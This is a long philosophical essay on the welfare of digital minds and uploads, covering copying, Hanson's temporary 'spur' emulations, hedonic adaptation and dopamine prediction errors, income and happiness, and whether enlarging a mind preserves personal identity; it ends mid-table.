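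The figure of 2,160 in the table therefore makes sense only from Mira's point of view before the split, and only if she should add the branches together. Branching identity implies that each future is hers, but not that she should add them up. She could consistently care about them as ten versions of the next ten days rather than as a hundred days of life. On this point, branching identity may not differ much in practice from Parfit's view.

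Copies could benefit Mira in another way if welfare consists in getting what one wants. Perhaps she wants to compose an opera and become a surgeon, but has time for only one. Two copies could each do one. If she mainly wants the opera to exist, a copy could satisfy that desire whether or not the copy is Mira, but so could a stranger. If she wants to write it herself, the benefit again depends on whether the copy is Mira.

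### Copies made for a day's work

The copies Robin Hanson forecasts in *The Age of Em* have much less time to enjoy themselves. He expects most uploads to be temporary copies, which he calls "spurs". An upload makes a spur at the start of a working day, and the spur ends or retires by the end of that day. Many spur tasks take about one subjective hour. Hanson estimates that using spurs cuts the cost of work by a factor of two or three, though the original upload doesn't learn from what they do.

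Competition between copies would also push wages down. Hanson predicts that nearly all wages would fall to within about four times the cost of the hardware and other support an upload needs. In the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, he says these wages would barely cover the cost of existing. He argues that these uploads needn't suffer hunger, pain or sickness, and that they would spend their leisure in beautiful virtual worlds. A critic in Econlib (2016) accuses Hanson of greatly overstating how good their lives would be, and asks whether parents whose child was going to earn a subsistence wage would feel better on learning that most people in history had earned no more.

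Spurs would presumably miss most of the leisure, since they exist to work. This weakens the assumption that copying leaves the welfare rate unchanged. An hour of a spur's life may be as good as an hour of anyone else's work, but it is probably worse than the average hour of a life that also includes evenings and weekends. If computation goes mainly to spurs, *q* could fall even though each spur is a perfect copy.

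Hanson thinks uploads would see the end of a spur as choosing to forget part of their own life, rather than as a death. If they are right, an upload that makes ten one-hour spurs has ten extra hours of life, all of them at work. Forgetting those hours wouldn't cancel their welfare, just as forgetting a pleasant evening doesn't mean you didn't enjoy it. If they are wrong, ten other people have each lived for an hour, and the upload that made them gains only the finished work and whatever it earns.

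Uploads' acceptance of this arrangement would be weak evidence that it was good for them, because employers would most often copy those willing to make spurs. Bostrom and Shulman warn that, if there is demand for compliance, one unusually compliant mind could copy itself into a huge exploited underclass. They conclude that informed consent is not a reliable safeguard in such cases.

### Individual and collective efficiency

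The difference between the world's gain and Mira's also raises a problem for Shulman and Bostrom's list of nine paths. A super-beneficiary is efficient at producing well-being for itself, but the first path they list to creating one is reproductive capacity. David Mathers, in *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'*, objects that this confuses individuals with groups. Even if digital minds come to outnumber humans, that is evidence only that their total welfare will be large, not that they are more efficient than humans, either individually or as a group. Mathers allows that Shulman and Bostrom may have just put the passage under the wrong heading.

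The formula supports Mathers. Since *N* cancels out of the return, each of Mira's ten copies is exactly as efficient as she was. Copying would make Mira herself a more efficient beneficiary only if we counted her copies' welfare as hers but not the computation used to run them, and it would be strange to count one without the other.

Shulman and Bostrom could reply that copying spreads out the cost of creating a mind. Let *F* be the one-off cost of scanning a brain and tuning its emulation, measured in units of computation, and let *H* be the total hours that all the copies live. The return is then

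*q*/(*c* + *F*/*H*).

Suppose *F* is a million units, while *c* is 100 and *q* is 1 as before. A single upload that lives for 10,000 hours has a return of 0.005. Ten copies, each living as long, have a return of about 0.009. One upload that lived ten times as long would have the same return as the ten copies. The return cannot exceed 0.01, however many copies there are. Native minds would benefit from copying in the same way, because developers could use one training run for all the copies.

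Copying can still greatly affect how much welfare there is. One upload may have a maximum speed or run out of things to do, but new copies can keep using computation for as long as there is hardware to run them. Copying therefore lets uploads as a group use almost unlimited resources, but it lets an individual upload do so only on the more generous views of what happened to Mira.

### Whether native minds could own their copies' welfare

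Native digital minds can also copy themselves, and the arguments about whether a second run adds experience apply equally to them. The main difference might be who benefits. Humans evolved without copies and tend to think of themselves as one person in one place. Engineers could design a native mind that regarded all its copies as itself and was as pleased by a copy's good fortune as by its own.

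Bostrom and Shulman suggest that related AI instances might share rights and responsibilities, for example over intellectual property or reputation. They compare this to holding people responsible for what they did when they were younger, and note that two instances of an AI may be more alike than a person and their distant past self. *Branching Is Not a Bug; It’s a Feature* defends branching identity in connection with legal and moral responsibility. But shared responsibility doesn't imply shared welfare, since business partners can be liable for each other's debts without feeling each other's pleasures.

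Whether a change of attitude would be enough depends on the theory of welfare. On a hedonist theory, each copy's pleasure still occurs in that copy, whatever the others think about it. A copy might feel extra pleasure on hearing that another was happy, but that would not make all of the other's welfare its own, just as a parent's pleasure in a child's happiness does not make all of the child's welfare the parent's.

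A preference theory gives attitudes more weight. If a native mind wants its copies to flourish and they do, it gets what it wants. But ten such copies would each want all ten to flourish, so ten good lives would satisfy a hundred desires. Welfare would then grow with the square of the number of copies, which looks more like double counting than a real benefit.

Sharing memories would make a bigger difference than sharing concern. Engineers might design native minds whose copies regularly combined everything they had learned and experienced. Each copy would then remember the others' experiences as part of its own past, and it would be more natural to call them one subject with many simultaneous experiences. Aaronson asks whether trillions of replicas would each have their own awareness or form "a single awareness that experiences trillions of times more than we do". Minds that combined their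 memories would at least come closer to the second possibility than Mira's ten copies do.

Uploads would find this harder, because merging the memories of two diverged brains would take far more than the modest tweaks Hanson expects to be possible at first. But uploads could change their attitudes without any engineering. Hanson expects the copies of one person to form a "clan" whose members trust each other more than identical twins do today. An upload who grew up in such a clan might care about its copies much as a native mind would, although each copy would still remember only its own day.

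## Whether an emulated brain keeps human limits on enjoyment

Each of Mira's ten copies would run a working model of a human brain, and humans tend to enjoy things less as they repeat them or get used to them. The tenth strawberry is less delicious than the first, and a pay rise that thrilled someone in January feels ordinary by June. If an emulation keeps these limits, the welfare rate *q* could fall as an upload's subjective years accumulate, and each extra unit of computation would add less welfare than the one before.

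### What an upload would inherit

Besides hunger, boredom and tolerance, Shulman and Bostrom mention a limit on the pleasures of status and power. Only a few people can be at the top, so no amount of computation could give these pleasures to everyone.

Uploading alone wouldn't remove any of this. An upload that never got bored would be an inaccurate copy of anyone who did.

Some of these limits would be easier to escape than others. Satiety depends heavily on signals from the body, such as a full stomach, and an upload's body is virtual. According to *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, hunger makes food more pleasant as well as more wanted. Programmers could therefore keep food pleasant for an upload, however much it had eaten, by sending hunger signals to its brain without altering the brain model.

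Tolerance, in which a repeated dose has less and less effect, involves chemical changes in and around cells. Simpler neuron models leave these changes out, so an emulation built on them might never develop tolerance. But the same chemistry also affects how pleasant an experience is in the first place, so an emulation without it might not reproduce pleasure correctly at all. Getting used to good things is harder to remove, because it seems to be closely tied to learning.

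### Neurons that respond to surprise

The best-studied example involves midbrain neurons that release dopamine. *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* (Schultz, 2010) reviews experiments that recorded single neurons in awake monkeys. When a monkey received unexpected food or juice, 75–80% of these neurons fired a burst within a tenth of a second. A fully predicted reward produced no burst, and when a predicted reward failed to arrive, the neurons fired less than usual. The neurons seem to signal the difference between the reward the animal gets and the reward it expected, called the reward prediction error.

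A standard model of learning shows how the response fades. Let *r* be the reward and *V* the brain's prediction of it. The prediction error is

*δ* = *r* − *V*

and after each reward the prediction moves part of the way towards what happened, from *V* to *V* + *αδ*, where *α* is the learning rate. Suppose the reward is always 10, the first one is a complete surprise, and *α* is 0.2. The errors are then 10, 8, 6.4 and so on, and by the tenth reward the error is about 1.3. Even if the rewards continue forever, the errors add up to only 10/0.2 = 50. If pleasure were nothing but prediction error, an upload that repeated one treat for a million subjective years would get no more from it than from five complete surprises.

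Bigger rewards might not help for long either. In one experiment Schultz describes, a visual cue indicated to a monkey which two amounts of juice were equally likely. The monkey's neurons responded equally to the larger amount in every pair, even when it was ten times as large in one pair as in another, because they had adjusted to the range on offer. Schultz suggests that the fading response may be one reason unchanging rewards lose their appeal and people always want more.

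These findings are solid but have exceptions. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, write that the resemblance between dopamine signals and prediction errors is probably one of the most replicated findings in neuroscience. But they report that many dopamine neurons behave differently and that dopamine release can rise steadily as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects. In an experiment cited in *Dopamine neurons learn relative chosen value from probabilistic rewards*, 12% of the neurons still responded to fully predicted rewards, though the monkeys may not have been completely certain the rewards would come.

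A more serious problem is that dopamine may not produce pleasure. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* distinguishes "wanting", which depends on the large dopamine system, from "liking", which depends on a few small and fragile "hedonic hotspots" elsewhere. So a monkey whose dopamine neurons have stopped responding to juice may enjoy it as much as before.

In Blain and Rutledge's *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward* (2020), 75 people bet repeatedly on races between two cars, with a prize for each car that varied at random. Players had to learn from experience which car was more likely to win, and they rated their happiness every three or four races. Their ratings depended much more on how surprising a win or loss was than on the size of the prize. In the best model, ratings also depended somewhat on how likely the player thought a win was.

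*Mood as Representation of Momentum* similarly explains mood by the accumulated effect of unexpected outcomes. If that holds outside the laboratory, an upload living in paradise would come to expect it, and its mood would return towards normal. However, a few hundred bets are weak evidence about centuries of life, and Blain and Rutledge measured passing changes in happiness, not how good it is to be at one's normal level.

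Native digital minds might have the same limit. Dudhabhate and Costa point out that computer scientists use prediction errors to train artificial systems, including programs that play backgammon and chess at master level. If pleasure depends on prediction error in every kind of mind, a native mind that learns this way would also get used to its rewards. Its designers could try to make its pleasure depend on the reward (*r*) instead of the prediction error (*δ*), but nobody knows which computations, if any, would make a machine feel pleasure.

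### Better hours and more hours

Extra computation could improve an upload's life by making each hour better or by adding hours, and the gains from one could level off while the gains from the other continue. The closest human evidence about better hours comes from studies of income, since money can make a day more pleasant without making it longer.

Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported in 2010 that happiness stopped rising once people earned about $75,000 a year. Matthew Killingsworth found no such limit in a later study, which collected 1.7 million reports from 33,391 employed American adults. Participants' phones asked them, typically three times a day, how they felt at that moment. To resolve the conflict, Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023), in *Income and emotional well-being*, reanalysed Killingsworth's data together. They concluded that average happiness rises with the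 logarithm of income:

happiness = *a* + *b* ln(income)

On this curve, every doubling of income goes with the same gain in happiness, so a rise from $50,000 to $100,000 matches one from $100,000 to $200,000. An extra dollar is worth *b* divided by income, so it does 100 times as much for someone on $40,000 as for someone on $4 million, as Knowledge at Wharton's *Why Income Inequality in America Is Hurting Collective Happiness* explains. The curve never becomes flat, but each equal gain in happiness requires twice as large a raise as the one before.

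Happiness also rises only slightly with each doubling of income. Between household incomes of $15,000 and $250,000, median happiness differed by about five points on a 100-point scale, or roughly 1.2 points per doubling. If the pattern continued, a ten-point gain would require about 280 times the income.

Killingsworth and colleagues found a plateau among the least happy 15–20% of people, whose happiness barely rose with income above $100,000. They suggest that money doesn't relieve the miseries that remain at that point, such as bereavement or clinical depression. Among the happiest 30%, happiness seemed to rise faster above $100,000 than below it. Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, objects that the analysis took the $100,000 threshold from Kahneman and Deaton's work without testing whether it was right. When Arslan fitted a curve without fixing its shape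 in advance, the evidence for any plateau was weak, and there was little data above $200,000.

Other work mostly supports the logarithmic shape. *Machine learning in the prediction of human wellbeing* analysed large surveys with algorithms that assume no particular curve, and the results followed the logarithmic one. A 2024 study by Killingsworth, described in Knowledge at Wharton's *Can Money Buy Happiness for Millionaires*, compared over 33,000 American workers with two groups of very wealthy people from earlier research. Average life satisfaction was just above 4 out of 7 for people on low incomes and close to 6 for the wealthy. But American and German diary data from 2010 to 2015 showed no overall relation between income and happiness. Most of these studies compare different people at one time, so they don't show that money causes the difference.

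Nobody has studied how extra computation would affect the welfare an upload gets from an hour of life, but using it for a grander virtual house is a lot like spending money on a real one. Suppose an hour of an upload's life takes 100 units of computation for its brain and *x* units for its surroundings, and yields 1 + 0.1 ln(*x*) units of welfare. The table shows two ways to use 240,000 units of computation in one day.

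| Use of the computation | Hours of experience | Welfare per hour | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human speed, with 9,900 units an hour for surroundings | 24 | 1.92 | 46 |
| 92 times human speed, with 9 units an hour for surroundings | 2,202 | 1.22 | 2,686 |

Nine units an hour is close to the best choice with these invented numbers. Once its surroundings are that good, an upload should use the rest of its computation to run faster, which gives it more subjective time. If subjective time is the right measure, this lets the upload avoid the limit that rich people run into.

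Rich people seem to be short of time. Knowledge at Wharton's *More Money Makes People Happier but Not at Work* describes Killingsworth's analysis of 1.8 million reports from nearly 30,000 employed Americans. Happiness outside working hours rose with income, but for most people happiness at work did not, and higher earners tended to work longer. Killingsworth says people need time to enjoy a higher income. An upload could buy that time directly, but Hanson's uploads might work 12 subjective hours a day, which would leave them little free time.

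### After a few subjective centuries

The table assumes that an upload's last hour is as good as its first. That seems reasonable for 2,202 hours (about three months), but an upload running at 1,000 times human speed would experience three centuries in less than four calendar months.

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson thinks that uploads would wear out mentally within a few subjective centuries. He argues that brains become inflexible as they adapt to particular environments, so an upload would eventually be unable to compete with younger ones and would have to retire. This ageing comes from experience, so it would affect an upload even if its simulated cells never deteriorated.

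But Hanson's claim is about productivity. A retired upload that could no longer learn a new trade might still enjoy its garden and friends. *The Age of Em* also predicts that older uploads would prefer peace to excitement and be less neurotic, which suggests they might need less novelty to be content. Inflexibility would reduce welfare more on an objective-list theory, since it would limit what an old upload could discover or achieve. These claims all extrapolate from people who have lived about a century at most.

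Memory is also limited, because a brain has a finite number of synapses. An upload that kept learning would eventually lose old memories or stop forming new ones. Some forgetting would help enjoyment. A reader who has forgotten who the murderer is can enjoy a detective novel again, and in the learning model above, a prediction that fades from memory makes another surprise possible. But forgetting would also weaken the upload's psychological connection to the person who first uploaded.

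The philosopher Bernard Williams argued in 1973, in *The Makropulos Case*, that an endless life would have to become unbearable. The essay takes its name from a character in a play by Karel Čapek, Elina Makropulos, who has been 42 for 300 years thanks to an elixir. She is bored and cold, and refuses to take any more of it. Williams thought that everything that could happen to a person of her character, and make sense to her, had already happened. Williams saw only two possibilities for anyone in her position:

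1. If a person's character stays the same, the experiences that suit it will eventually run out.
2. If the character changes enough to make new things interesting, it is doubtful that the person has any reason now to want that later life.

John Martin Fischer replied to Williams in 1994 that many pleasures are repeatable. People may want to climb a particular mountain only once, but they go on wanting good meals, music and sex, as long as these are spaced far enough apart. This fits what biologists know about satiety, which is that appetites come back. Fischer's reply is convincing for lives of a few centuries. Williams could still answer that such pleasures make life pleasant for someone who already has a reason to go on, but don't provide that reason.

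Even if Williams was right that boredom eventually sets in, it matters when. An upload that ran out of interests after 10,000 good years would reach saturation more than a hundred times later than a biological person. By then it would have gained a great deal of welfare from computation, though a native mind without such a limit could go on gaining.

Unlike Makropulos, an upload that was tired of everything could also go back to a copy from its first year and find the world fresh again. *The Age of Em* estimates that uploads could afford to save an archive copy every five subjective minutes. It is uncertain whether the upload would benefit from going back, because it would lose everything it had experienced since that copy was made, and a life spent repeating the same decade raises the same doubts as Kent's identical Alices.

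### Whether engineers could remove the limits

Shulman and Bostrom see two problems with radically improving human pleasure: the difficulty of intervening in a living brain and the risk to personal identity. Uploading would greatly reduce the difficulty of intervening.

Engineers could pause an emulation, change the strength of every receptor of one type, and observe the result. If it was bad, they could return to the saved version, whereas a surgeon usually cannot undo damage to a brain. The engineers could also try a change on a copy first, but the copy would suffer any misery the change caused.

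Engineers who can change any number in a brain model may still not know which numbers to change. *The Age of Em* assumes that brains remain so poorly understood that nobody can usefully reorganise an emulation beyond "a limited set of tweaks", though Hanson imagines a time when engineers have found 1,000 useful ones. In the competitive economy he describes, they would probably choose tweaks that made uploads more productive, which may not be the ones that made them happier.

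Hanson's disagreement with Shulman and Bostrom is partly about timing. Hanson describes an economy that begins as soon as emulation works, while Shulman and Bostrom mainly discuss what minds could be like at technological maturity. A few tweaks might also be enough to increase an upload's enjoyment greatly. *Deep Brain Stimulation in the Nucleus Accumbens for Binge Eating Disorder*, a study in rats, cites experiments in which tiny injections of opioid drugs into hedonic hotspots doubled or tripled the animals' pleasure reactions to sweet tastes. An engineer who knew where an upload's hotspots were could try to produce the same effect by changing a few settings. The effect might not last, because a faithful emulation might develop tolerance to the change.

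### Electrodes that bypass satiety

Two medical cases show what can happen when a human brain's reward circuits are stimulated directly. In 1972 Charles Moan and the psychiatrist Robert Heath described a young man, known as B-19, who had electrodes in the septal region, deep in the front of the brain. When they gave him a button that controlled the current, he pressed it as many as 1,500 times in a three-hour session and protested when they disconnected him. In 1986 Russell Portenoy and colleagues described a woman with an electrode in her thalamus to treat chronic pain. The stimulation also aroused her sexually. At her worst she used it all day, neglecting her family and hygiene, and developed a sore on the finger that turned the dial.

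Neither patient seems to have had enough. Prediction errors are one possible explanation. Food triggers a dopamine response only if the brain didn't expect it, but an electrode may activate the circuit whatever the brain expects. Dudhabhate and Costa describe an experiment in which researchers used light to activate rats' dopamine neurons while the rats received a reward they expected. The rats learned as if the reward had been a surprise. Some researchers similarly explain addiction as a prediction error that never shrinks.

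These cases are poor evidence that an upload could have endless pleasure. The cases are few, all the patients were ill, and Heath was trying to change B-19's sexual orientation, which gave him a motive to report strong effects. Pressing a button many times also shows how much someone wants the stimulation, which may be very different from how much they like it. The woman sometimes begged her family to keep the device from her and then demanded it back, which sounds more like craving than pleasure.

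An engineer who made the same mistake could create an upload that has an unlimited desire for computation but gets very little enjoyment from it. Under a simple preference theory, the upload would still have high welfare, because it would keep getting what it most wanted. Shulman and Bostrom mention a stricter version, in which satisfying a desire adds to welfare only if the person endorses having it. The woman who begged her family for help clearly didn't endorse her desire, at least some of the time.

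### How far an upload could change and still benefit

The risk to identity may be greater when the brain is software, since an upload could make changes in an afternoon that no surgeon would attempt. The size of the risk depends on which limit the engineers remove. Keeping an upload's appetite from fading during a meal would hardly threaten its identity, but removing its ability to get used to things might if this interfered with learning, which shapes a person's habits, tastes and character.

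Engineers might be able to raise an upload's mood without stopping it from learning. Shulman and Bostrom cite David Pearce, who proposed that people could live on "gradients of bliss". Everything would feel better than it does now, but good events would still feel better than bad ones, so a disappointing day would be very pleasant but less so than usual. These differences in feeling could still guide behaviour.

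This would improve the upload's hedonic skew, meaning that it would spend more of its time at the pleasant end of the familiar human scale. Some people are already much more cheerful than others, and someone who recovers from a long depression remains the same person. So there is little reason to think an upload would cease to exist if engineers gave it the temperament of a very happy human. A change that made the upload indifferent to its children's troubles would be more worrying, even if the change felt wonderful.

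If engineers tripled an upload's welfare rate from 1 to 3 while each hour still took 100 units of computation, its return would be 0.03. The native minds in the first example had a return of 0.25, about eight times as high. To match them, the upload would need an emulation that used less computation or a much higher welfare rate still.

Making each hour much more enjoyable might require expanding the hedonic range to include pleasures that no human brain can produce. Amplifying existing circuits may not be enough, because the brain's hedonic hotspots are small and neurons can fire only so fast. Engineers would probably have to add new structures to the emulation. That would go well beyond Hanson's tweaks and make it much less certain that the person who uploaded would be the one enjoying the result.

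## Whether a larger mind would be better off and still the same person

Besides running an upload faster or copying it, engineers could use extra computation to enlarge its mind, so that it perceived, understood or felt more at once. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, suggests that extra processors may not make a mind think faster if its work is hard to divide, but could give it something like a larger working memory. It could then follow more trains of thought at once and consider more when making a decision. It might also gain new senses. Sotala describes Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea of a "codic cortex", which would let a mind perceive the structure of computer code much as people see colours.

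Sotala examines how well digital minds could achieve their goals, which is different from how well their lives would go. A larger working memory would help an upload win at chess but might not make the game more fun.

### How welfare might grow with size

Shulman and Bostrom's argument about mind scale, the last of their nine paths, depends on whether welfare or cost rises faster as minds get bigger. Let *n* be the size of a mind, measured by the computation it uses per subjective hour, with an ordinary upload as 1. Suppose its welfare rate is proportional to *n*ᵃ. Its welfare return to compute is then proportional to

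*n*ᵃ/*n* = *n*ᵃ⁻¹.

In the first example, an upload used 100 units of computation and gained 1 unit of welfare each hour, so a budget of 240,000 units of computation gave it 2,400 units of welfare. The table shows what happens if the upload doubles in size.

| Exponent *a* | Welfare per hour | Computation per hour | Return | Welfare from 240,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 200 | 0.0071 | 1,697 |
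| 1 | 2 | 200 | 0.01 | 2,400 |
| 1.5 | 2.83 | 200 | 0.0141 | 3,394 |

If *a* is 0.5, the larger upload gets more welfare per hour but only half as many hours from the same computation, so it would gain more by staying small and running faster. If *a* is 1, growing and running faster give the same welfare. Growing is better only if *a* is above 1. With *a* at 1.5, an upload 625 times its original size would match the native minds' return of 0.25, although native minds could also grow and keep their lead.

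The choice is different for an upload that already runs as fast as the hardware allows. It could make copies, but their welfare may not be its own. Growing larger would then make it better off at any positive *a*. With *a* at 0.5, four times the computation would double its welfare in each hour and sixteen times would quadruple it, so its welfare would keep rising, but by less for each unit of computation added.

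If the exponent *a* is constant, the most efficient mind is either the smallest or the largest possible, unless *a* is exactly 1, in which case size makes no difference. Shulman and Bostrom point out that if small minds are the efficient ones, insects may already have a much greater total capacity for welfare than humanity. For the return to peak at human size, *a* would have to be above 1 for minds smaller than ours and below 1 for larger ones. They think this coincidence is somewhat unlikely, though it would be less surprising if well-being were defined in terms of human experience or human nature. The argument is convincing, but it supports shrinking an upload as much as enlarging it.

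An upload could probably manage with a little less computation. Shulman and Bostrom note that much of the cortex processes high-resolution vision, yet blind people seem to be just as aware as anyone else. An upload that didn't mind blurry vision could use the computation this saved for something it enjoyed more.

There may also be a limit to how much a larger mind could feel, because a pleasure that takes up all of a mind's attention seems unable to get more intense. Shulman and Bostrom reply in a footnote that a larger mind might be "more conscious" and so contain a greater amount of this maximal pleasure. That may be true, but they don't explain how to measure the amount.

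### Whether more neurons mean more welfare

The closest thing to evidence about *a* comes from comparisons of humans with other animals. A human has about 390 times as many neurons as a chicken, so if capacity for welfare is proportional to the number of neurons, a human has about 390 times the capacity. Shriver grants in *What Neuron Counts Can and Can't Tell Us about Moral Weight* that counting neurons is clearly better than ignoring animals altogether, but argues in a summary for Rethink Priorities against three reasons for relying on neuron counts alone.

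One reason to think a larger mind would be better off is that more neurons bring more intelligence. But a brain's processing power also depends on how its neurons connect, how far apart they are and how soon each can fire again. It is also doubtful that intelligence makes feelings stronger. Few people think a child's pain matters less because the child would do worse on an intelligence test. Intelligence may even reduce suffering, since knowing that a pain will soon be over makes it easier to bear.

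Another reason is that more brain tissue might produce more feeling. Shriver reports that one study linked greater sensitivity to pain with a thicker cortex in one region, but that others linked more pain with less brain volume. After hundreds of brain-imaging experiments on pain, researchers still cannot reliably read its intensity from a scan. The pattern of activity seems to matter more than the number of active neurons.

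The last reason is that each ability relevant to welfare needs a minimum number of neurons. Shriver accepts this but points to bees, which play and can recognise objects across senses despite their very small brains. Uploads would start with a human brain, which is already past every threshold anyone has identified. Growth would help an upload in this way only if further thresholds existed above the human level.

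Shriver concludes that neuron counts should be one factor among several. The same research project's median estimate was that chickens have about a third of a human's capacity for welfare. If the whole difference came from neuron counts, *a* would be ln 3/ln 390, or about 0.18, and an upload that doubled in size would have only 14% more welfare per hour.

That figure is very rough, partly because chickens and humans differ in many ways besides size. The project also assumed hedonism, so its estimates concern only how intense an animal's feelings can be, as *Is RP's Moral Weights Project too animal friendly?* explains. On an objective-list theory, a larger mind might gain much more, because it could understand and achieve more.

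Some critics object to how the project averaged over rival theories. Suppose a human is equally likely to have 390 times a chicken's capacity for welfare or the same capacity. If the chicken's capacity is set at 1, the human's expected capacity is about 196. If the human's is set at 1, the chicken's is about 0.5, so a human seems to count for only two chickens. The project measured everything against humans, which favours small animals.

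An upload deciding whether to grow can use an hour of its present life as a natural unit of welfare. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance that welfare is proportional to size and a 90% chance that extra size adds nothing. Growing to 100 times its size would then give it an expected 10.9 units per hour. Running 100 times faster would use about the same computation and give it 100 units per clock hour, if subjective time is the right measure.

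Critics also raise the case of a billion minds merged into one highly integrated mind that does as much computation as all of them together. If size adds almost nothing to welfare, the merger would destroy nearly all of it, which is hard to believe. But Bostrom's thought experiment about a computer with thick wires suggests that extra material adds no experience if it only does the same job twice. To gain welfare from its size, the merged mind would need parts that did something new, and nobody knows which new functions would add welfare.

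In *But didn’t RP prove that cortical neuron counts are fake?*, someone who co-wrote a related Rethink Priorities article says they used to defend neuron counts but changed their mind because of colleagues and further research. An exponent below 1 seems more likely for pleasure and pain, but the evidence is too weak to rule out a higher one.

### Starting from a human mind

Engineers could build a native digital mind at whatever size turned out to be best, but an upload has to start as a human mind. Enlarging that mind benefits the person who uploaded only if the larger mind is still the same person.

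An upload would also be harder to enlarge than a native digital mind. Sotala observes that engineers could make an artificial intelligence easy to understand and modify, and that it could even read its own design documents, whereas uploads might exist before anyone fully understands the brain. Testing changes on thousands or millions of copies might reveal which changes work before anyone knows why. But it couldn't show whether the original person had survived, because a copy that was no longer the same person might still report feeling wonderful.

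Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, argues that growth could be very good for most people. He defines a posthuman as a being whose health, cognition or emotional capacity greatly exceeds what any human can now reach without new technology. Such beings could live far more varied lives than humans can, and he thinks it would be odd if the best lives were all among the human ones. He compares humanity to a tribe that has never left its narrow valley and could expect to find some valuable things in the vast country outside. The argument makes it plausible that better lives exist, but not that they would be worth the computation they need.

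Bostrom also sees that becoming someone with a better life may not benefit the person who changes. Suppose Joseph Haydn had a better life than Joe Bloggs, even by Bloggs's own standards. Turning Bloggs into Haydn might still be bad for Bloggs, who would lose his memories, goals and whole personality.

### Agar's case against radical enhancement

The philosopher Nicholas Agar thinks most people have good reason to refuse radical enhancement, which would take their abilities far beyond the present human range. In *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles*, Agar (2014) says that becoming a posthuman or a chimpanzee would be bad for him, given what he values, though there is nothing objectively inferior about being either. In his view, people care about Jane Austen's novels because of what they reveal about human beings and the distinctively human ways they relate to their families.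 In an abstract for Aarhus University's *Human Futures seminar*, Agar adds that even if some enhancement is good for us, more may not be better.

A chapter of Agar's book *Truly Human Enhancement* deals with the threat to identity. John Danaher, writing for IEET, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, reconstructs the argument roughly as follows:

1. Memories of one's own life are an essential part of one's identity.
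2. The brain rebuilds these memories each time, using the person's present knowledge and interests.
3. Radical enhancement could change that knowledge and those interests so much that the person could no longer rebuild the memories, or wouldn't care to.
4. Therefore radical enhancement could destroy the person's identity.

Danaher had just cycled 120 kilometres and felt it was an achievement, but a radically enhanced Danaher might think the ride too trivial to remember. An upload could store a perfect record of it and never look at it. However, losing interest in a memory seems much less serious than ceasing to exist. Adults take little interest in most of what delighted them as toddlers, but we still regard them as the same people.

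The argument is stronger when it concerns values. A review of *Truly Human Enhancement* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes Agar's comparison with the film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, in which aliens take over people, who keep all their memories but acquire the aliens' values. Hardly anyone would want to survive like that. *Enhancement and the Conservative Bias* suggests that people who regard certain relationships as part of who they are find the prospect of changed attitudes especially unattractive.

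Bostrom replies that, unlike Bloggs, someone could become posthuman and keep a great deal of their old self. He thinks the case for survival is strongest when:

- the changes add or improve abilities without sacrificing old ones;
- they happen gradually, over a long period;
- the person chooses each step freely and competently;
- the person can still use their old abilities from time to time;
- they keep their old memories and many of their basic desires;
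- they keep many of their old relationships;
- the changes fit their life story and their idea of themselves.

Bostrom doesn't think every condition has to hold completely. He argues that we shouldn't judge enhancement more strictly than migration, a change of career or a religious conversion. He also compares enhancement to growing up, which vastly increases an infant's mental abilities but isn't bad for the infant. He would probably say that posthumans could still enjoy Austen, since people who learn to appreciate Schoenberg can still love folk songs.

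Agar answers that most children want to grow up, so it makes sense to judge their choices by what their adult selves will think, but adults who don't expect radical enhancement needn't care whether an imaginary posthuman would find their marriages worthless. This is a good defence of people who would rather stay as they are. It is a much weaker reason for an upload that is eager to grow to hold back, and Agar says that adults who expect radical enhancement are in the same position as children.

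### Whether gradual growth would help

Suppose an upload grows by 1% every subjective month. It doubles in size in about six years and is 1,000 times larger after 58. No single month's growth seems likely to end the upload's life. But if it ran at 1,000 times human speed, those 58 years would take three weeks of calendar time, and its biological friends would see a sudden change.

When Danaher suggested gradual change as a way to preserve identity, Agar replied that dementia is also gradual and people still have good reason to avoid it. He is right that a bad result is still bad when it happens slowly. But dementia is bad because of what it takes away, and a mind might grow without losing anything.

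The important question is therefore whether growth adds to the original mind or replaces parts of it. If each month's growth also replaced 1% of whatever remained of the upload's original memories and character, only about a thousandth would be left after 58 years. The resulting mind would still be psychologically continuous with the person who uploaded, but it would have almost no direct connection with them. If growth only added to the mind, all of the original could remain. Gradual growth helps mainly by giving an upload time to notice losses and stop.

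Weir (2024), in *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism*, argues that the theories of identity on which people could most easily survive enhancement also give them less reason to care about surviving. He imagines an operation that replaces half of someone's brain with powerful circuits. On the intuitive view of identity, there is a yes-or-no fact about whether the person who wakes up is the patient, beyond all the physical and psychological facts. This view gives people a strong reason to care about surviving but no assurance that they would. On Derek Parfit's view, survival consists only of physical or psychological continuities, which the operation might preserve. But Weir, following Parfit, holds that these continuities deserve much less concern than people usually have for their own future, and less still as they weaken. Anyone who accepts this should prefer enhancements that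 change human nature very little.

If Parfit's view makes every future matter less, however, it also makes an ordinary old age matter less. It counts against growth only where growth weakens the continuities further. Suppose an upload grows to ten times its size and gains ten units of welfare an hour, but then has only 30% as much reason to care about its future self. Each hour is worth three units to the upload now. Running ten times faster instead would be worth the full ten units an hour, at least until the extra years weakened the continuities too.

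### The dilemma for uploads

An upload that stays close to human gains less welfare from extra computation than it could, but one that grows until it matches the best native designs may no longer be the same person, or even human.

The best reply to the first half of the dilemma is that an upload may lose very little by staying small. If *a* is 1 or less, a larger mind gets no more welfare per unit of computation, and an upload can do at least as well by running faster. If *a* is 1.5, a single doubling in size, which might be a fairly moderate enhancement, raises welfare per unit of computation by 41%. A human-sized upload would still be at a disadvantage because of emulation overhead and the limits on its pleasures, but these have little to do with its size.

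The best reply to the second half is that an upload could grow by adding parts without changing the original emulation. Suppose the new parts are as efficient as the native minds in the first example, with a return of 0.25, and that their welfare adds to the original's.

| Computation for new parts, per hour | Total welfare per hour | Return | Share of welfare from the original mind |
|---|---|---|---|
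| 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 100% |
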